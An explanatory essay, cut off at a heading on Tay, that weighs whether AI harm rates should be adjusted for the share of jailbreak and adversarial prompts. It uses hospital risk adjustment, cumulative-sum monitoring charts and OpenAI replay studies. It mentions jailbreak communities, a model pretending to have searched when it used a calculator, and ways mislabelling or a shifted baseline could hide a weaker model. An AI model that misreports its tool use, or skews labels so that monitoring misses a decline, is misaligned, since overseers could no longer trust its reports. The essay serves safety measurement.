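# Whether to adjust AI harm rates for the share of adversarial prompts

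## How the mix of requests moves a harm rate, and what adjustment does

Companies that run AI systems such as chatbots count harmful outputs, such as replies that help with a crime, sexual material involving children, and abuse aimed at a group of people. Dividing that count by the number of requests over some period gives a harm rate. The rate depends on both how the system behaves and what people ask of it. In a month when many users try to get past the safeguards, the system will produce more harmful outputs than in a quiet month, even if the system itself hasn't changed.

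Hospital death rates have the same problem. Hospitals usually address it with risk adjustment, which Iezzoni, in *Getting Started and Defining Terms*, describes as accounting for patient-related factors before examining the outcomes of care. She gives the example of two men with the same type of lung cancer. Mr. A has a single nodule, which his doctors remove with good hope of a cure. Mr. B's cancer has spread widely, and he dies at home in hospice care. A hospital that treats many patients like Mr. B will record more lung cancer deaths than one that treats many like Mr. A, but that difference is not evidence of which gives better care. A hospital's case mix is the mix of patients it treats, and an AI system's is the mix of requests it receives, regardless of how well either handles them.

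No published work appears to settle whether attackers belong in an AI system's case mix. The argument for adjusting is that attacks come from outside the system, as illness comes from outside a hospital. But if safeguards exist mostly to withstand attacks, adjusting would seem to excuse a system for failing at their main purpose. The arithmetic is the same either way.

### Two kinds of request

An adversarial prompt is a request written to make a system produce output that its safeguards exist to prevent. The attack taxonomy of the US standards agency, NIST (2025), puts such requests under misuse enablement, in which an attacker deliberately gets around the owner's restrictions on the system's use. Jailbreaks are one kind of adversarial prompt. The definition depends on the writer's intent, so it includes prompts that the system refuses and excludes innocent questions that happen to draw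 harmful answers. Sustained attempts by one person or group make up an abuse campaign.

The adversarial share, or prevalence, is the fraction of requests that are adversarial. The attack success rate is the fraction of adversarial prompts that obtain a harmful output. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) computes it in the standard way, dividing successful jailbreaks by total attack prompts. Experimenters choose the prompts in a laboratory test, but attackers choose them in live traffic, so the live rate is an average over whatever the attackers sent. For the same reason, a system's robustness, its ability to withstand adversarial prompts, is meaningful only relative to a stated set of attacks.

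Write p for the adversarial share, a for the attack success rate and b for the harm rate on ordinary requests, meaning all the rest. The overall harm rate H is then

H = p·a + (1 − p)·b

This equation is true by definition. It can be rearranged as H = b + p·(a − b), so increasing the adversarial share p raises the harm rate in proportion to the gap between a and b. If attackers got harmful outputs just as often as everyone else, their share of prompts would not affect the harm rate.

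The gap between a and b is probably large in practice. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases in OpenAI's GPT-5 series, using another model to grade the replies. In GPT-5.4's deployment, 39.0 of every 100,000 assistant turns (single replies) contained disallowed hateful content, and 13.7 contained disallowed violent content. On a test set of real user prompts that had previously made a model misbehave, GPT-5.4's unsafe rates in those categories were 5.7% and 16.9%, roughly 150 and 1,200 times as high. Neither ratio is a clean estimate of a divided by b, because evaluators chose the prompts for their record of failure, whether or not attackers wrote them. Still, if a model's unsafe rate can vary more than a hundredfold with the choice of prompts, its harm rate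 will change when the mix of requests changes.

A harm rate can move when the traffic changes, even if the model stays the same. Williams and colleagues tested this with a form of replay, which means giving a model stored requests from earlier traffic. Replay can keep the requests fixed while the model changes, but here they kept the model fixed and changed the traffic. They ran GPT-5.4 on stored conversations from its own time in service and from that of its predecessor, GPT-5.2. The rate for a category of misbehaviour shifted by a factor of up to about 2.5. In the median category, rates also varied more within the life of one release than between one release and the next, though updates to the system's standing instructions make that comparison less clear. These results don't isolate the effect of attackers, since seasons, news and new features change traffic too.

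### Three months of a million requests

In a hypothetical example, a system receives 1,000,000 requests a month. In the baseline month, 2% of requests are adversarial. Harmful outputs result from 1% of adversarial prompts and 0.01% of ordinary requests, so the 20,000 adversarial prompts yield 200 harmful outputs and the 980,000 ordinary requests yield 98. Adversarial prompts account for about two-thirds of the 298 harmful outputs.

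Now suppose an abuse campaign triples the adversarial share to 6% for a month (the "campaign month"), while the system's harm rate for each type of request stays the same. The 60,000 adversarial prompts lead to 600 harms and the 940,000 ordinary requests lead to 94, for a total of 694.

Suppose instead that the traffic stays as it was, but the developer ships a model that resists attacks less well, so that 2.98% of adversarial prompts succeed. The 20,000 adversarial prompts now produce 596 harms, and the ordinary requests still produce 98. The total in this weaker-model month is again 694.

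Both months have a crude (unadjusted) harm rate of 69.4 per 100,000 requests, compared with 29.8 at baseline. Chance does not explain either rise, because if harms occur independently, a count that averages 298 has a standard deviation of about 17. But nobody can tell from the crude rate alone whether the model got worse in a given month.

Risk adjustment separates the two. CMS's *Risk Adjustment* (2017), a guide from the US agency that runs the Medicare insurance programme, describes the hospital version of the calculation. The expected number of deaths is the number of a hospital's actual patients who would have died if they had fared as similar patients do in the reference population. The observed number divided by the expected number is the observed-to-expected ratio, and a ratio of 1.2 means 20% more deaths than expected for that hospital's patients. Multiplying the ratio by the reference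 population's death rate gives a risk-adjusted rate. Regulators use these ratios. *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care* (Hubig, Lack and Mansmann, 2020) reports that Bavarian hospitals had an average ratio of 1.27 in 2016 and 1.18 in 2017 for severe stroke or death after open surgery on the carotid artery.

For the AI system the natural reference is its own past. The baseline is the earlier period whose harm rates, class by class, go into the expected number. Writing a₀ and b₀ for the baseline rates and N for this month's requests,

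expected harms = N·[p·a₀ + (1 − p)·b₀]

The adversarial share p is taken from the current month, and the two rates are taken from the baseline. In the campaign month, the expected number is 60,000 × 1% plus 940,000 × 0.01%, or 694, and the ratio of observed to expected is 1.0. The weaker-model month has the same traffic as the baseline, so the expected number is 298 and the ratio is 694 / 298, or 2.33.

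| | Baseline month | Campaign month | Weaker-model month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial share (p) | 2% | 6% | 2% |
| Attack success rate (a) | 1% | 1% | 2.98% |
| Harm rate on ordinary requests (b) | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Observed harms | 298 | 694 | 694 |
| Crude harm rate per 100,000 | 29.8 | 69.4 | 69.4 |
| Expected harms | 298 | 694 | 298 |
| Observed-to-expected ratio | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.33 |

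A ratio of 1.0 means the system performed as it did in the baseline, however good or bad that was. The ratio measures only whether the system did worse than before on similar requests. Even at 1.0, more than twice as many people may have been harmed in the campaign month as before.

### When adjustment can hide a weaker model

If the baseline is fixed and each request is labeled correctly, a developer cannot use the adjustment to hide a decline in the model by blaming attackers. The expected number of harms does not depend on how the current model behaved. If the attack success rate rises above a₀ and the harm rate on ordinary requests is no lower than before, observed harms exceed expected harms whenever some requests are adversarial.

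When the campaign coincides with the weaker model, the adjusted result is even slightly worse for the developer. With a 6% adversarial share and a 2.98% success rate, there are 1,882 observed harms and 694 expected harms, a ratio of 2.71. The same model in quiet traffic has a ratio of 2.33. The campaign makes the weakness more visible because a larger part of the expected harm comes from the class of requests where the model has become weaker.

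The difference between 2.71 and 2.33 is a small warning about the ratio, though, because both figures describe the same model with the same robustness. CMS acknowledges that its risk-adjusted rate assumes a hospital would do equally well or badly, in relative terms, with a different set of patients. That assumption is false in the example, where the weaker model does 2.98 times as badly on adversarial prompts and no worse on anything else. The single ratio is an average of the ratios for the two classes, weighted by expected harms. A gain in one class can also cancel a loss in the other. If harms from ordinary requests fell to zero while the attack success rate rose to 1.49%, the baseline's traffic would again yield 298 harms, and the ratio would be 1.0 despite the more successful attacks. The standard answer is stratification, which means reporting a separate rate for each class of request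 instead of one adjusted figure. CMS suggests it when performance differs between groups of patients, and it takes almost no extra work in an AI system with two classes.

The other ways of hiding a decline all change the expected number, for example by moving the baseline. If the developer recomputes a₀ after the weaker model has been in service for a month, the new a₀ is 2.98%, and the next bad month has a ratio of 1.0. Statisticians who monitor surgery met this problem early. *Cumulative risk adjusted mortality chart for detecting changes in death rate* (Poloniecki, Valencia and Littlejohns, 1998) presented a heart surgery chart that kept adjusting its survival estimates for recent performance. In *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts*, Steiner, Cook and colleagues (2000) objected that continual updating can let small gradual changes go undetected.

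Wrong labels can do the same damage. Suppose that in the weaker-model month a classifier wrongly marks 40,000 ordinary requests as adversarial. The apparent share is now 6%, the expected number rises to 694, and the ratio drops from 2.33 to 1.0. Steiner and colleagues describe an equivalent in surgery, where some risk factors rest on the surgeon's own judgement. A surgeon can knowingly or unwittingly overstate them until he or she always seems to beat the prediction. This is partly why clinical practice adjusts only for factors that care has not influenced. More subtly, a weaker model may attract more attackers, so that p rises because a did. The ratio would still show the decline, but the expected number would include the extra traffic as if the model had not caused it.

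Even honest people with good data can disagree about what rate to expect. Iezzoni recounts how Massachusetts gave several commercial vendors identical records of 2,528,624 hospital discharges and asked for hospital-wide death rates. The vendors' four methods produced different results. One reason may be that they analysed different patients, since one method covered 95% of the discharges and another 28%. Two AI developers with different classifiers for adversarial prompts should expect similar disagreement.

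### Watching the rate request by request

Hospitals that don't want to wait for a monthly ratio use the cumulative sum chart, which they update after every patient and which began in factories in the 1950s. Like the crude rate, the standard chart doesn't account for patients' risk. Steiner and colleagues point out that it may therefore signal merely because surgeons have started to receive more high-risk patients, and their risk-adjusted version corrects for that.

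The chart starts at zero. After each case one adds a weight W to the running total, and if the total falls below zero one resets it to zero, so that a long good spell cannot build up credit against a later bad one. When the total reaches a preset control limit, the chart signals. In the simplified form that Hubig and colleagues give, the weight is

W = y·log R − log(1 − r + R·r)

where y is 1 for a harm and 0 otherwise, r is the expected risk for that case, R is the odds ratio that the chart is to detect, and the logarithm is natural. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen; R = 2 means looking out for a doubling of the odds, which for rare events is very nearly a doubling of the risk.

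The formula for W compares how likely a case's outcome is if the odds of harm have been multiplied by R with how likely it is if nothing has changed. If the odds have been multiplied by R, a case with expected risk r has a probability of harm of R·r / (1 − r + R·r). W is the logarithm of the ratio of the outcome's probability under that hypothesis to its probability under no change. Each case therefore adds to or subtracts from the evidence for deterioration according to how much more or less likely its outcome would be if the odds had changed.

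An outcome counts for more when it was less likely for that patient. In Steiner and colleagues' cardiac data, with R = 2, the death of a patient in the lowest risk group (2.5% expected mortality) adds 0.67 and a survival subtracts 0.024. For a patient whose chance of dying was a little over half, a death adds 0.26 and a survival subtracts 0.43.

Carried over to the AI example, the weights look different. The expected risk is 1% for an adversarial prompt and 0.01% for an ordinary request. With R = 2 the formula gives:

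| | Harmful output | No harmful output |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial prompt (r = 1%) | +0.683 | −0.00995 |
| Ordinary request (r = 0.01%) | +0.693 | −0.00010 |

A harm raises the chart by almost the same amount whichever class of request it comes from, because even a 1% risk is small by the standards of heart surgery. Nearly all the adjustment comes from requests that cause no harm. An adversarial prompt that causes no harm lowers the chart about 100 times as much as a harmless ordinary request does. It takes about 69 harmless outcomes from adversarial prompts to offset one harm from an adversarial prompt, and about 6,900 harmless ordinary requests to offset one harm from an ordinary request.

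Ignoring the resets at zero, the weights add up to about −90 in the baseline month, −210 in the campaign month and +184 in the weaker-model month. The campaign month's total is lower than the baseline's because its tens of thousands of extra resisted attacks outweigh its 396 extra harms. On an unadjusted chart, which gives every request the same expected risk of 0.0298%, the weights would add up to about +183 in both the campaign month and the weaker-model month, and the chart would signal in both.

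The chart is closely related to the observed-to-expected ratio. When r is small, log(1 + r) is nearly r, so for R = 2 the sum of the weights is close to 0.693 times the observed harms, minus the expected harms. On average, the chart rises only when the ratio exceeds about 1.44. A smaller increase in harms can still trigger a signal by chance, but slowly. Detecting a 20% rise in harms promptly requires a smaller R, and Steiner and colleagues compare choosing R to setting the smallest clinically important effect in a trial.

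A simpler method is to plot observed minus expected harms, as the variable life-adjusted display, a chart widely used in surgery, does for deaths. This method is slower to signal a change. When Steiner and colleagues set both kinds of weight to give a false alarm about once in 9,600 patients and then doubled the odds of death, the chart with weights W took 215 patients on average to signal, and the one based on observed minus expected deaths took 485. Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate*, reached the same conclusion from simulations and advised hospitals that keep the variable life-adjusted display to run the risk-adjusted chart in the background.

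Steiner and colleagues' heart surgery series, 6,994 operations at one British centre from 1992 to 1998, shows what adjustment can change. They estimated the risks from the first two years and then held them fixed. Trainee surgeons had a death rate of 2.5%, against 6.6% overall, and the unadjusted chart signalled around March 1995 that they were doing unusually well. But they had been getting the easier cases, and after adjustment their results were only as good as expected. The unadjusted chart for one experienced surgeon signalled a deterioration near the end of 1994, but the chart adjusted for how sick the patients were did not. Adjustment could not remove one bias. When a trainee's operation ran into serious trouble, a consultant took over and the case went on the consultant's record, which would have made the trainees' results look better and the consultants' look worse. The risk score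 could not correct for this because surgeons compute it before the operation.

A higher control limit produces fewer false alarms but takes longer to detect a real change. Steiner and colleagues used 4.5, which at their centre meant a false alarm about once in nine years. In the weaker-model month, the AI system's chart would reach 4.5 after roughly 25,000 requests, less than a day's traffic, but a limit meant for a few thousand operations would also produce far too many false alarms at a million requests a month. Hubig and colleagues suggest simulating many periods in which nothing has changed, recording the chart's highest point in each, and setting the limit at the 99th percentile of those peaks, which gives a 1% probability of a false alarm per simulated period. Their main difficulty was that some hospitals had too few patients. With about seven cases a year, most charts missed a real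 deterioration. A large AI service has far more data. Even with a limit of 20, the chart would signal the weaker model's change in a little over three days, so label quality matters far more than sample size.

Using the chart on adversarial traffic is an extrapolation from surgery. In the nearest published proposal for AI, *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026) suggest using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts to track how often clinicians disagree with an AI model that grades medical text. They say that a signal should prompt a review of the case mix as well as the system. This fits the surgical advice, since the chart can show that there were more deaths than expected but not why. The usual false alarm calculations assume that each patient's outcome is independent of the last one's, which fits adversarial traffic poorly because an attacker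 who finds a prompt that works will send it again.

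## The case for adjusting: developers do not choose who attacks them

A developer has considerable control over how its model responds to attacks, but very little over how many attacks arrive. People outside the company decide that, often for reasons unrelated to the model. The case for adjusting rests on this difference. A measure of a developer's work should change when the work gets better or worse, but the crude harm rate also changes when outsiders attack more or less often.

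Nobody appears to have published this argument for AI harm rates. It extends hospital practice and draws partly on what social media companies have written about their own statistics. Research on attackers fits it fairly well. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026) cites an earlier count of 131 jailbreak communities on platforms such as Reddit and Discord, and *Data Security in Large Language Models* (2025) describes users sharing, reusing and adapting one another's jailbreak prompts. With this much copying, one person's prompt could spread to thousands of conversations within days. Neither work measures how attack volume changes over time, so the size of any surges is a guess, but a steady volume would be surprising. A model with a reputation for weakness may also attract attackers, which would make the developer responsible for part of the volume, but the argument requires only that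 a large part be outside the developer's control.

### What goes wrong without adjustment

An unadjusted chart will raise false alarms during abuse campaigns, even small ones. The hypothetical system receives a million requests a month, 2% of them adversarial, and produces 298 harmful outputs in the baseline month. If its developer investigates whenever the monthly count is more than three standard deviations above normal, the threshold is about 350. Each extra percentage point of adversarial share adds about 99 harms, so a rise from 2% to a little over 2.5% is enough to trigger an investigation. That is roughly 5,200 extra adversarial prompts in a month, which one person with a script could send.

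A false alarm wastes the time staff spend looking for a fault that isn't there. It may also lead them to make the model refuse more, which makes it less useful to ordinary users. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company's safety report for that model, acknowledges that its stricter cybersecurity safeguards can create friction for benign users. That friction may be acceptable if the safeguards close a real gap, but it is hard to justify if the model never got worse. After a few investigations that find nothing, people will probably stop taking the chart seriously.

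An alarm during a campaign isn't false, since the developer ought to know about the campaign and respond to it. But the harm rate is an indirect way to detect a campaign. Adjustment already requires an estimate of the adversarial share, and the developer can watch that share directly.

The opposite error, in which a falling crude rate hides a weaker model, is harder to notice. Suppose attackers lose interest and the adversarial share drops from 2% to 0.5%, in the same month that the developer ships a weaker model, on which 2.98% of attacks succeed instead of 1%. The 5,000 adversarial prompts produce 149 harmful outputs and the ordinary requests about 100. The crude rate falls from 29.8 to 24.9 per 100,000, which looks like an improvement on an unadjusted chart. But the expected number of harms for that traffic is only about 150, so the observed-to-expected ratio is 1.66. If the attackers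 return in their old numbers, the crude rate will jump to 69.4, and the developer will look for a cause in the month of the jump instead of the month the weaker model shipped.

Crude harm rates also distort comparisons between companies. Suppose two companies run the same model. One sells it to firms that vet their staff, and 0.1% of its requests are adversarial. The other offers it free to anybody, and 4% are. With the baseline success rates, the first company has a crude harm rate of 11.0 per 100,000 and the second 49.6. If the second company then halves its attack success rate to 0.5%, its harm rate falls to 29.6, which is still 2.7 times the first company's, even though its system is now more robust. The quickest way for it to catch up would be to close the free service, but honest users would lose access and the attackers would presumably go elsewhere.

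### How social media companies treat attack volume

Meta has for years had a similar problem with its count of the posts and accounts it has acted against for breaking its rules. Meta's *Content actioned* warns that this count can change because of "external factors that are out of our control". In its example, spammers share 10 million posts containing the same malicious link, and Meta detects the link and removes them all. The count rises sharply, mostly because the spammers made a crude attack that month. It may then fall dramatically even if Meta's detection is improving.

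This has happened on a large scale at Facebook. Youn (2019), in *Facebook takes down more than 3 billion fake accounts in 6 months*, reported that the company attributed an increase in removals to automated attacks by people trying to create accounts in bulk. Schultz (2019), then Facebook's head of analytics, wrote in *How Does Facebook Measure Fake Accounts?* that unsophisticated attacks "can totally dominate our numbers" but pose little risk to users, because Facebook blocks most of the accounts within minutes.

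These are the closest published statements to the argument from control, but they support it only in part. They concern counts of enforcement, which rise when the defence works, whereas an AI harm rate counts failures. Facebook's remedy was also not risk adjustment. Schultz recommends measuring prevalence, which is the percentage of active accounts that are fake, not the share of attempts that are attacks. Prevalence reflects what got past the defences, and Facebook doesn't adjust it for the volume of attacks, even in a bad month. The crude AI harm rate is already a measure of that kind. Similarly, Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *GPT-5.6*, a blog review of that model's system card, that he doesn't much mind whether somebody can jailbreak a model into hateful statements, so long as hateful outputs are rare in practice.

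Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* attributes its spam figures both to spammers' tactics and to the company's own ability to detect them. So the social media precedent supports the premise that attackers can dominate a safety statistic, but it doesn't establish that adjusting is the right response.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) comes closer to case-mix reasoning when it discusses laboratory tests. It describes a fixed set of adversarial prompts on which two older models, GPT-5.5 Thinking and GPT-5.6 Sol, refused less often than Astra did. OpenAI says the older models' lower scores are expected because the attacker models that wrote the prompts were instructed to jailbreak GPT models. It adds that scores on such prompts do not represent performance on real traffic. By this reasoning, a poor score depends partly on who was attacking. Someone who accepts this for a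 laboratory test would need a reason to reject it for live traffic, where the developer has even less control over the prompts.

### How far rates move in live traffic

This matters in practice only if real harm rates move a lot for reasons other than the model. The best public evidence comes from Williams and colleagues at OpenAI, who used 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They wanted to forecast, before releasing a new model, how often it would misbehave, rather than to study risk adjustment. The forecasts required assuming that the new model's traffic would resemble its predecessor's. Where they failed, a change in traffic may be one reason.

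The researchers sample user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. For each one, they keep the conversation up to and including that message, discard the reply, and have the new model write its own. Another model then grades the new reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven are unsafe content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and the other nine are mostly dishonesty, such as lying about tool use. After the release, the grading model also grades replies from live traffic ("production"), and the researchers compare the two rates of misbehaviour.

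They also tracked production rates from week to week. The median category varied more within one release than between releases, which favours adjustment. But above the 75th percentile the pattern reversed, and new models accounted for more of the largest jumps. This offers less support for adjustment, because those are the changes regulators would most want to catch.

Some of the week-to-week variation may come from changes OpenAI made while the models were in use, including updates to their standing instructions. A fair measure of performance should include the effects of the developer's own changes, which is a reason to discount the variation.

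The other reason is chance. The GPT-5.1 sample has about 200,000 conversations from four weeks, or about 50,000 a week. If the weekly rates come from that sample, self-harm content, at 5.5 per 100,000, would appear fewer than three times in a typical week, and chance alone could easily double or halve the count. The researchers left out weeks with less than half the median sample, which reduces this noise but can't remove it. The problem is much smaller for common categories such as harassment.

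### When the live rate and the replayed rate disagree

The change from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 is the most striking example for this argument. In two categories, the production rate rose substantially while both measures that used stored prompts fell. Those measures were replay and the share of unsafe answers on what OpenAI calls challenging prompts, a test set of prompts that had caused failures before.

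| GPT-5.1 → GPT-5.2 | Production rate per 100,000 turns | Replay rate per 100,000 turns | Unsafe answers on challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 53.0 → 88.7 | 56.2 → 37.8 | 6.6% → 3.9% |
| Violent wrongdoing | 19.7 → 24.9 | 14.8 → 6.2 | 4.1% → 2.1% |
| Hate | 38.0 → 17.8 | 37.9 → 27.6 | 15.9% → 2.1% |

Replay predicted that disallowed sexual content would fall by about a third, but in production it rose by about two-thirds. For "violent wrongdoing", which means help with violent crime, replay predicted a fall of more than half, but the production rate rose by a quarter. Replay also predicted a fall in graphic violence, but the production rate barely rose, from 11.3 to 11.4. The table includes hate for contrast, because all three measures fell in that category.

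People who favor adjusting would say that GPT-5.2 was the safer model in all three categories but happened to receive more adversarial traffic in two of them. On this view, judging OpenAI by the production rate in those two categories would have penalized it for making its model safer.

But the replay could have been wrong, because it runs outside the live product, and the model may behave differently if the replay environment doesn't match the product. Williams and colleagues investigated this for the next release, GPT-5.4. Replaying GPT-5.4 on openings from its own time in service should reproduce its production rate, so any gap must come from the replay environment or from chance. The gap between that replay and the one on openings from GPT-5.2's time in service reflects the change in traffic.

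The environment caused most of the largest errors. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator but behaves as though it had run a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, and production had 35.2, about 21 times as many. The researchers attribute this error mainly to the environment, and they suspect that such errors arose chiefly because replay and live ChatGPT used different software to generate replies. They estimate that with a perfect environment, the largest remaining error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold, caused by the change in traffic.

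A flawed replay could also explain why GPT-5.2 looked safer in the forecast than in production. The study's tables contain some evidence against this. GPT-5.2 appears in them a second time, as the starting point for the comparison with GPT-5.4, and there its replay rates are 100.3 for sexual content and 26.2 for violent wrongdoing, both close to its production rates. These figures apparently come from GPT-5.2 answering openings from its own period, although Williams and colleagues don't say so. If they do, the same model produced 2.7 times as much disallowed sexual content on its own traffic as on its predecessor's, and 4.2 times as much help with violent wrongdoing. That would be strong evidence that the traffic had changed.

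The researchers also improved their replay software in the spring of 2026. If the two sets of figures come from different versions, the software could explain the gap instead of the users. A cleaner test would run both models on both sets of openings with the same version. If GPT-5.1 also did much worse on GPT-5.2's openings, the traffic would probably be the cause. The tools for such a test have since improved. In the GPT-5.6 card, published in July 2026, OpenAI reports a median error of 1.2-fold when it replays GPT-5.5 on GPT-5.5's own conversations and compares the result with production. The software changed so much that OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5, which shows how much a comparison across versions can mislead.

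The same card compares GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-5.5 by replaying both on GPT-5.5's conversations. OpenAI says it does this "to remove the role of confounders in our pipeline", by which it means faults in the replay, not attackers, but the method also holds the traffic fixed. From this comparison, OpenAI forecast a 40% increase in disallowed sexual content, from 0.05% to 0.07% of turns. If it had instead compared GPT-5.6 Sol's first month in service with GPT-5.5's last, a change of that size could have come from differences in how people used the models.

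### How much of the movement belongs to attackers

*Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI's summary of the study, treats the error analysis as good news because engineers can fix a replay environment more easily than they can predict what users will do. It is good news for forecasters, but a 2.5-fold error, though small beside a 21-fold one, is large for someone reading a chart of harm rates. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, production rates changed by less than 2.5-fold in eight of the nine content categories for which the study gives a full comparison. A cumulative sum chart set to detect a doubling of the odds would eventually signal if traffic alone raised the rate 2.5-fold. However, that figure is the worst case among the categories, and most would have moved less.

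Other results in the study count against adjusting. Across three releases and nine content categories, production harm rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Replaying old traffic predicted the direction of 12, missing only sexual content in GPT-5.2, while challenging prompts predicted 7. Replay should have been a poor guide if outsiders had caused most of these changes. For example, disallowed sexual content involving minors rose from 2.4 to 9.4 per 100,000 turns between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. The replay rate also rose, from 3.0 to 4.6, as did the share of unsafe answers on challenging prompts, from 0.9% to 8.7%. Shifts in traffic may have added to the increase, but a developer would have been wrong to blame it all on users.

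The study also did not measure the adversarial share. Its graders labelled the model's replies as acceptable or not, but nobody labelled the requests by their writers' intent. A two-thirds rise in disallowed sexual content is about what the hypothetical system would show if its adversarial share doubled from 2% to 4%, but it could equally come from ordinary users writing more romantic fiction that drifts into explicit scenes.

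The sample may well underrepresent attackers. It includes only ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and it leaves out Temporary Chats, conversations with file attachments, and all traffic through the API, which other companies' software uses to call the model. Someone planning serious misuse has obvious reasons to prefer a channel the study doesn't cover. OpenAI also cautions that the method can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages. The most serious kinds of misuse may be rarer than that, in which case the study can't show whether their rate depends on the attackers or the model.

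Another difficulty with treating changed openings as outside the developer's control is that an opening can include the model's own earlier replies. If GPT-5.2 was a little more willing than GPT-5.1 to begin a suggestive story, more of its conversations would have reached the point where the next reply was likely to break the rules. In a replay, this would look like harder traffic, even though the model's earlier replies had helped cause it.

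The study therefore gives good support to a modest version of the argument. Harm rates at a large AI company can move substantially because the conversations changed, and a crude rate will sometimes rise when the model has become safer, or fall when it has become less safe. To support the version about attackers, someone must also show that adversarial prompts cause a large part of that movement and that they arrive for reasons the developer did not influence. OpenAI could probably find out by labelling the requests in its stored conversations as well as the replies.

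## The case against adjusting: withstanding attack is part of the job

If OpenAI labelled its stored requests and found that attackers had caused most of the movement in its harm rates, someone could accept that finding and still refuse to adjust for it. A chatbot's safeguards exist largely to stop people who are trying to misuse it, whereas hospitals don't exist to stop people falling ill. On this view, an increase in attacks doesn't excuse the extra harm that results.

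Nobody appears to have published this case as an argument about AI harm rates, though parts of it appear in legislation, court filings and AI companies' safety documents. It consists of three arguments, and someone could accept any one of them without the others. The first is that people suffer the total harm, whatever caused it. The second is that attacks are predictable enough that developers have a duty to prepare for them. The third is that some safeguards work by reducing the number of attacks, and adjusting for that number leaves out their effect.

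### People suffer the total

In the hypothetical campaign month, harmful outputs rose from 298 to 694 while the observed-to-expected ratio stayed at 1.0. If one of the extra 396 outputs helped a man stalk his former partner, she has no reason to care that the model resisted attacks as well as it had the month before.

This matters most when a developer has promised to keep harm below some level. Suppose it told a regulator that the system would produce no more than 500 harmful outputs per million requests. The campaign month breaks that promise, even though nobody touched the model. For a limit L on the harm rate, the promise holds only while

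p ≤ (L − b) / (a − b)

With the baseline rates, that means an adversarial share of up to about 4%. Halving the attack success rate to 0.5% would raise that limit to about 8%. A developer who makes such a promise is therefore implicitly forecasting how many attackers will come. The observed-to-expected ratio takes the number of attackers as given, so it can't show that the forecast was wrong.

The crude harm rate is also an unreliable measure of total harm. If the number of ordinary requests doubled while attacks stayed level, the hypothetical system would produce 396 harmful outputs a month, a third more than before, but its crude rate would fall from 29.8 to 20.0 per 100,000. Concern for total harm therefore supports counting harms, ideally weighted by severity.

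Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has drafted a severity scale that roughly tracks danger in the world. It rates jailbreaks of cybersecurity safeguards from 0 to 4, partly by how far they take an attacker beyond the tools already available. In one set of examples, a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw. The jailbreak gets a higher rating in December 2021, when no other tool is assumed to find the flaw, than today, when every scanner detects it and the rating is zero. The model does the same thing in both cases, so this would be a strange way to rate its resistance to attack, but it makes sense as a rating of risk. The scale is an early draft and covers single jailbreaks, so it doesn't settle how to report a harm rate.

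### Attacks are foreseeable

A company that puts a chatbot on the open internet can be fairly sure it will face an abuse campaign, because people copy jailbreaks so freely, though it can't know when the campaign will come or how large it will be. Since the company can foresee such campaigns, it has some duty to prepare for them, even if they are bad luck, as supporters of adjusting suggest.

People who study risk management broadly agree that developers have a duty to anticipate misuse. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) write that organisations must consider a system's "foreseeable misuses" as well as its intended uses. They add that frameworks for anticipating misuse remain immature and that most organisations do not systematically list misuse scenarios. Immature methods partly excuse a developer who tried to foresee an attack and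 failed, but not one who never tried.

Anthropic's draft scale goes further by treating the likely number of attackers as a feature of the weakness itself. Two of its four scores measure how easily an attacker can obtain a jailbreak and how little effort it takes to turn it into a working attack. A technique that is already public gets the full score for discoverability, and one that takes months of specialist work gets zero. By this reasoning, when many people copy a simple public jailbreak, the surge is partly a consequence of how simple it was to attack the model the developer released, even though the developer didn't choose the attackers.

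### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, turns part of this duty into law. Article 3 defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside a system's intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems to evaluate the risks that may emerge from intended use and such misuse, and to take measures against them. Article 15 requires these systems to be resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities.

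Article 55 covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable models, whose failures could cause large-scale harm. Their providers must conduct and document adversarial testing, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

| Provision | Whom it binds | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Article 3 (definition of misuse) | Nobody by itself | 2 February 2025 |
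| Articles 9 and 15 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment; 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers |
| Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | 2 August 2025, with fines possible from 2 August 2026 |

Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed the Act's dates for high-risk systems, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Providers of general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

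These provisions only partly fit jailbroken chatbots. Articles 9 and 15 apply to high-risk systems, and a chatbot isn't high-risk merely because millions of people use it, so they won't cover many of the systems whose harm rates are in question. Article 15 also refers to unauthorised third parties, a term that doesn't easily describe a registered user who has found a jailbreak prompt. Article 55 does cover the largest models, but it addresses systemic risk, and a few hundred hateful replies a month probably don't qualify.

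The Act supports the claim that developers must prepare for attack, but none of the four articles prescribes how to compute a harm rate or whether to adjust it. Article 9 comes closest. It requires providers to test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined beforehand, but it doesn't specify the metrics. The duty in Article 55 to report serious incidents fits the total-harm view, because the harm triggers a report whether or not the model has become worse.

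### Tay

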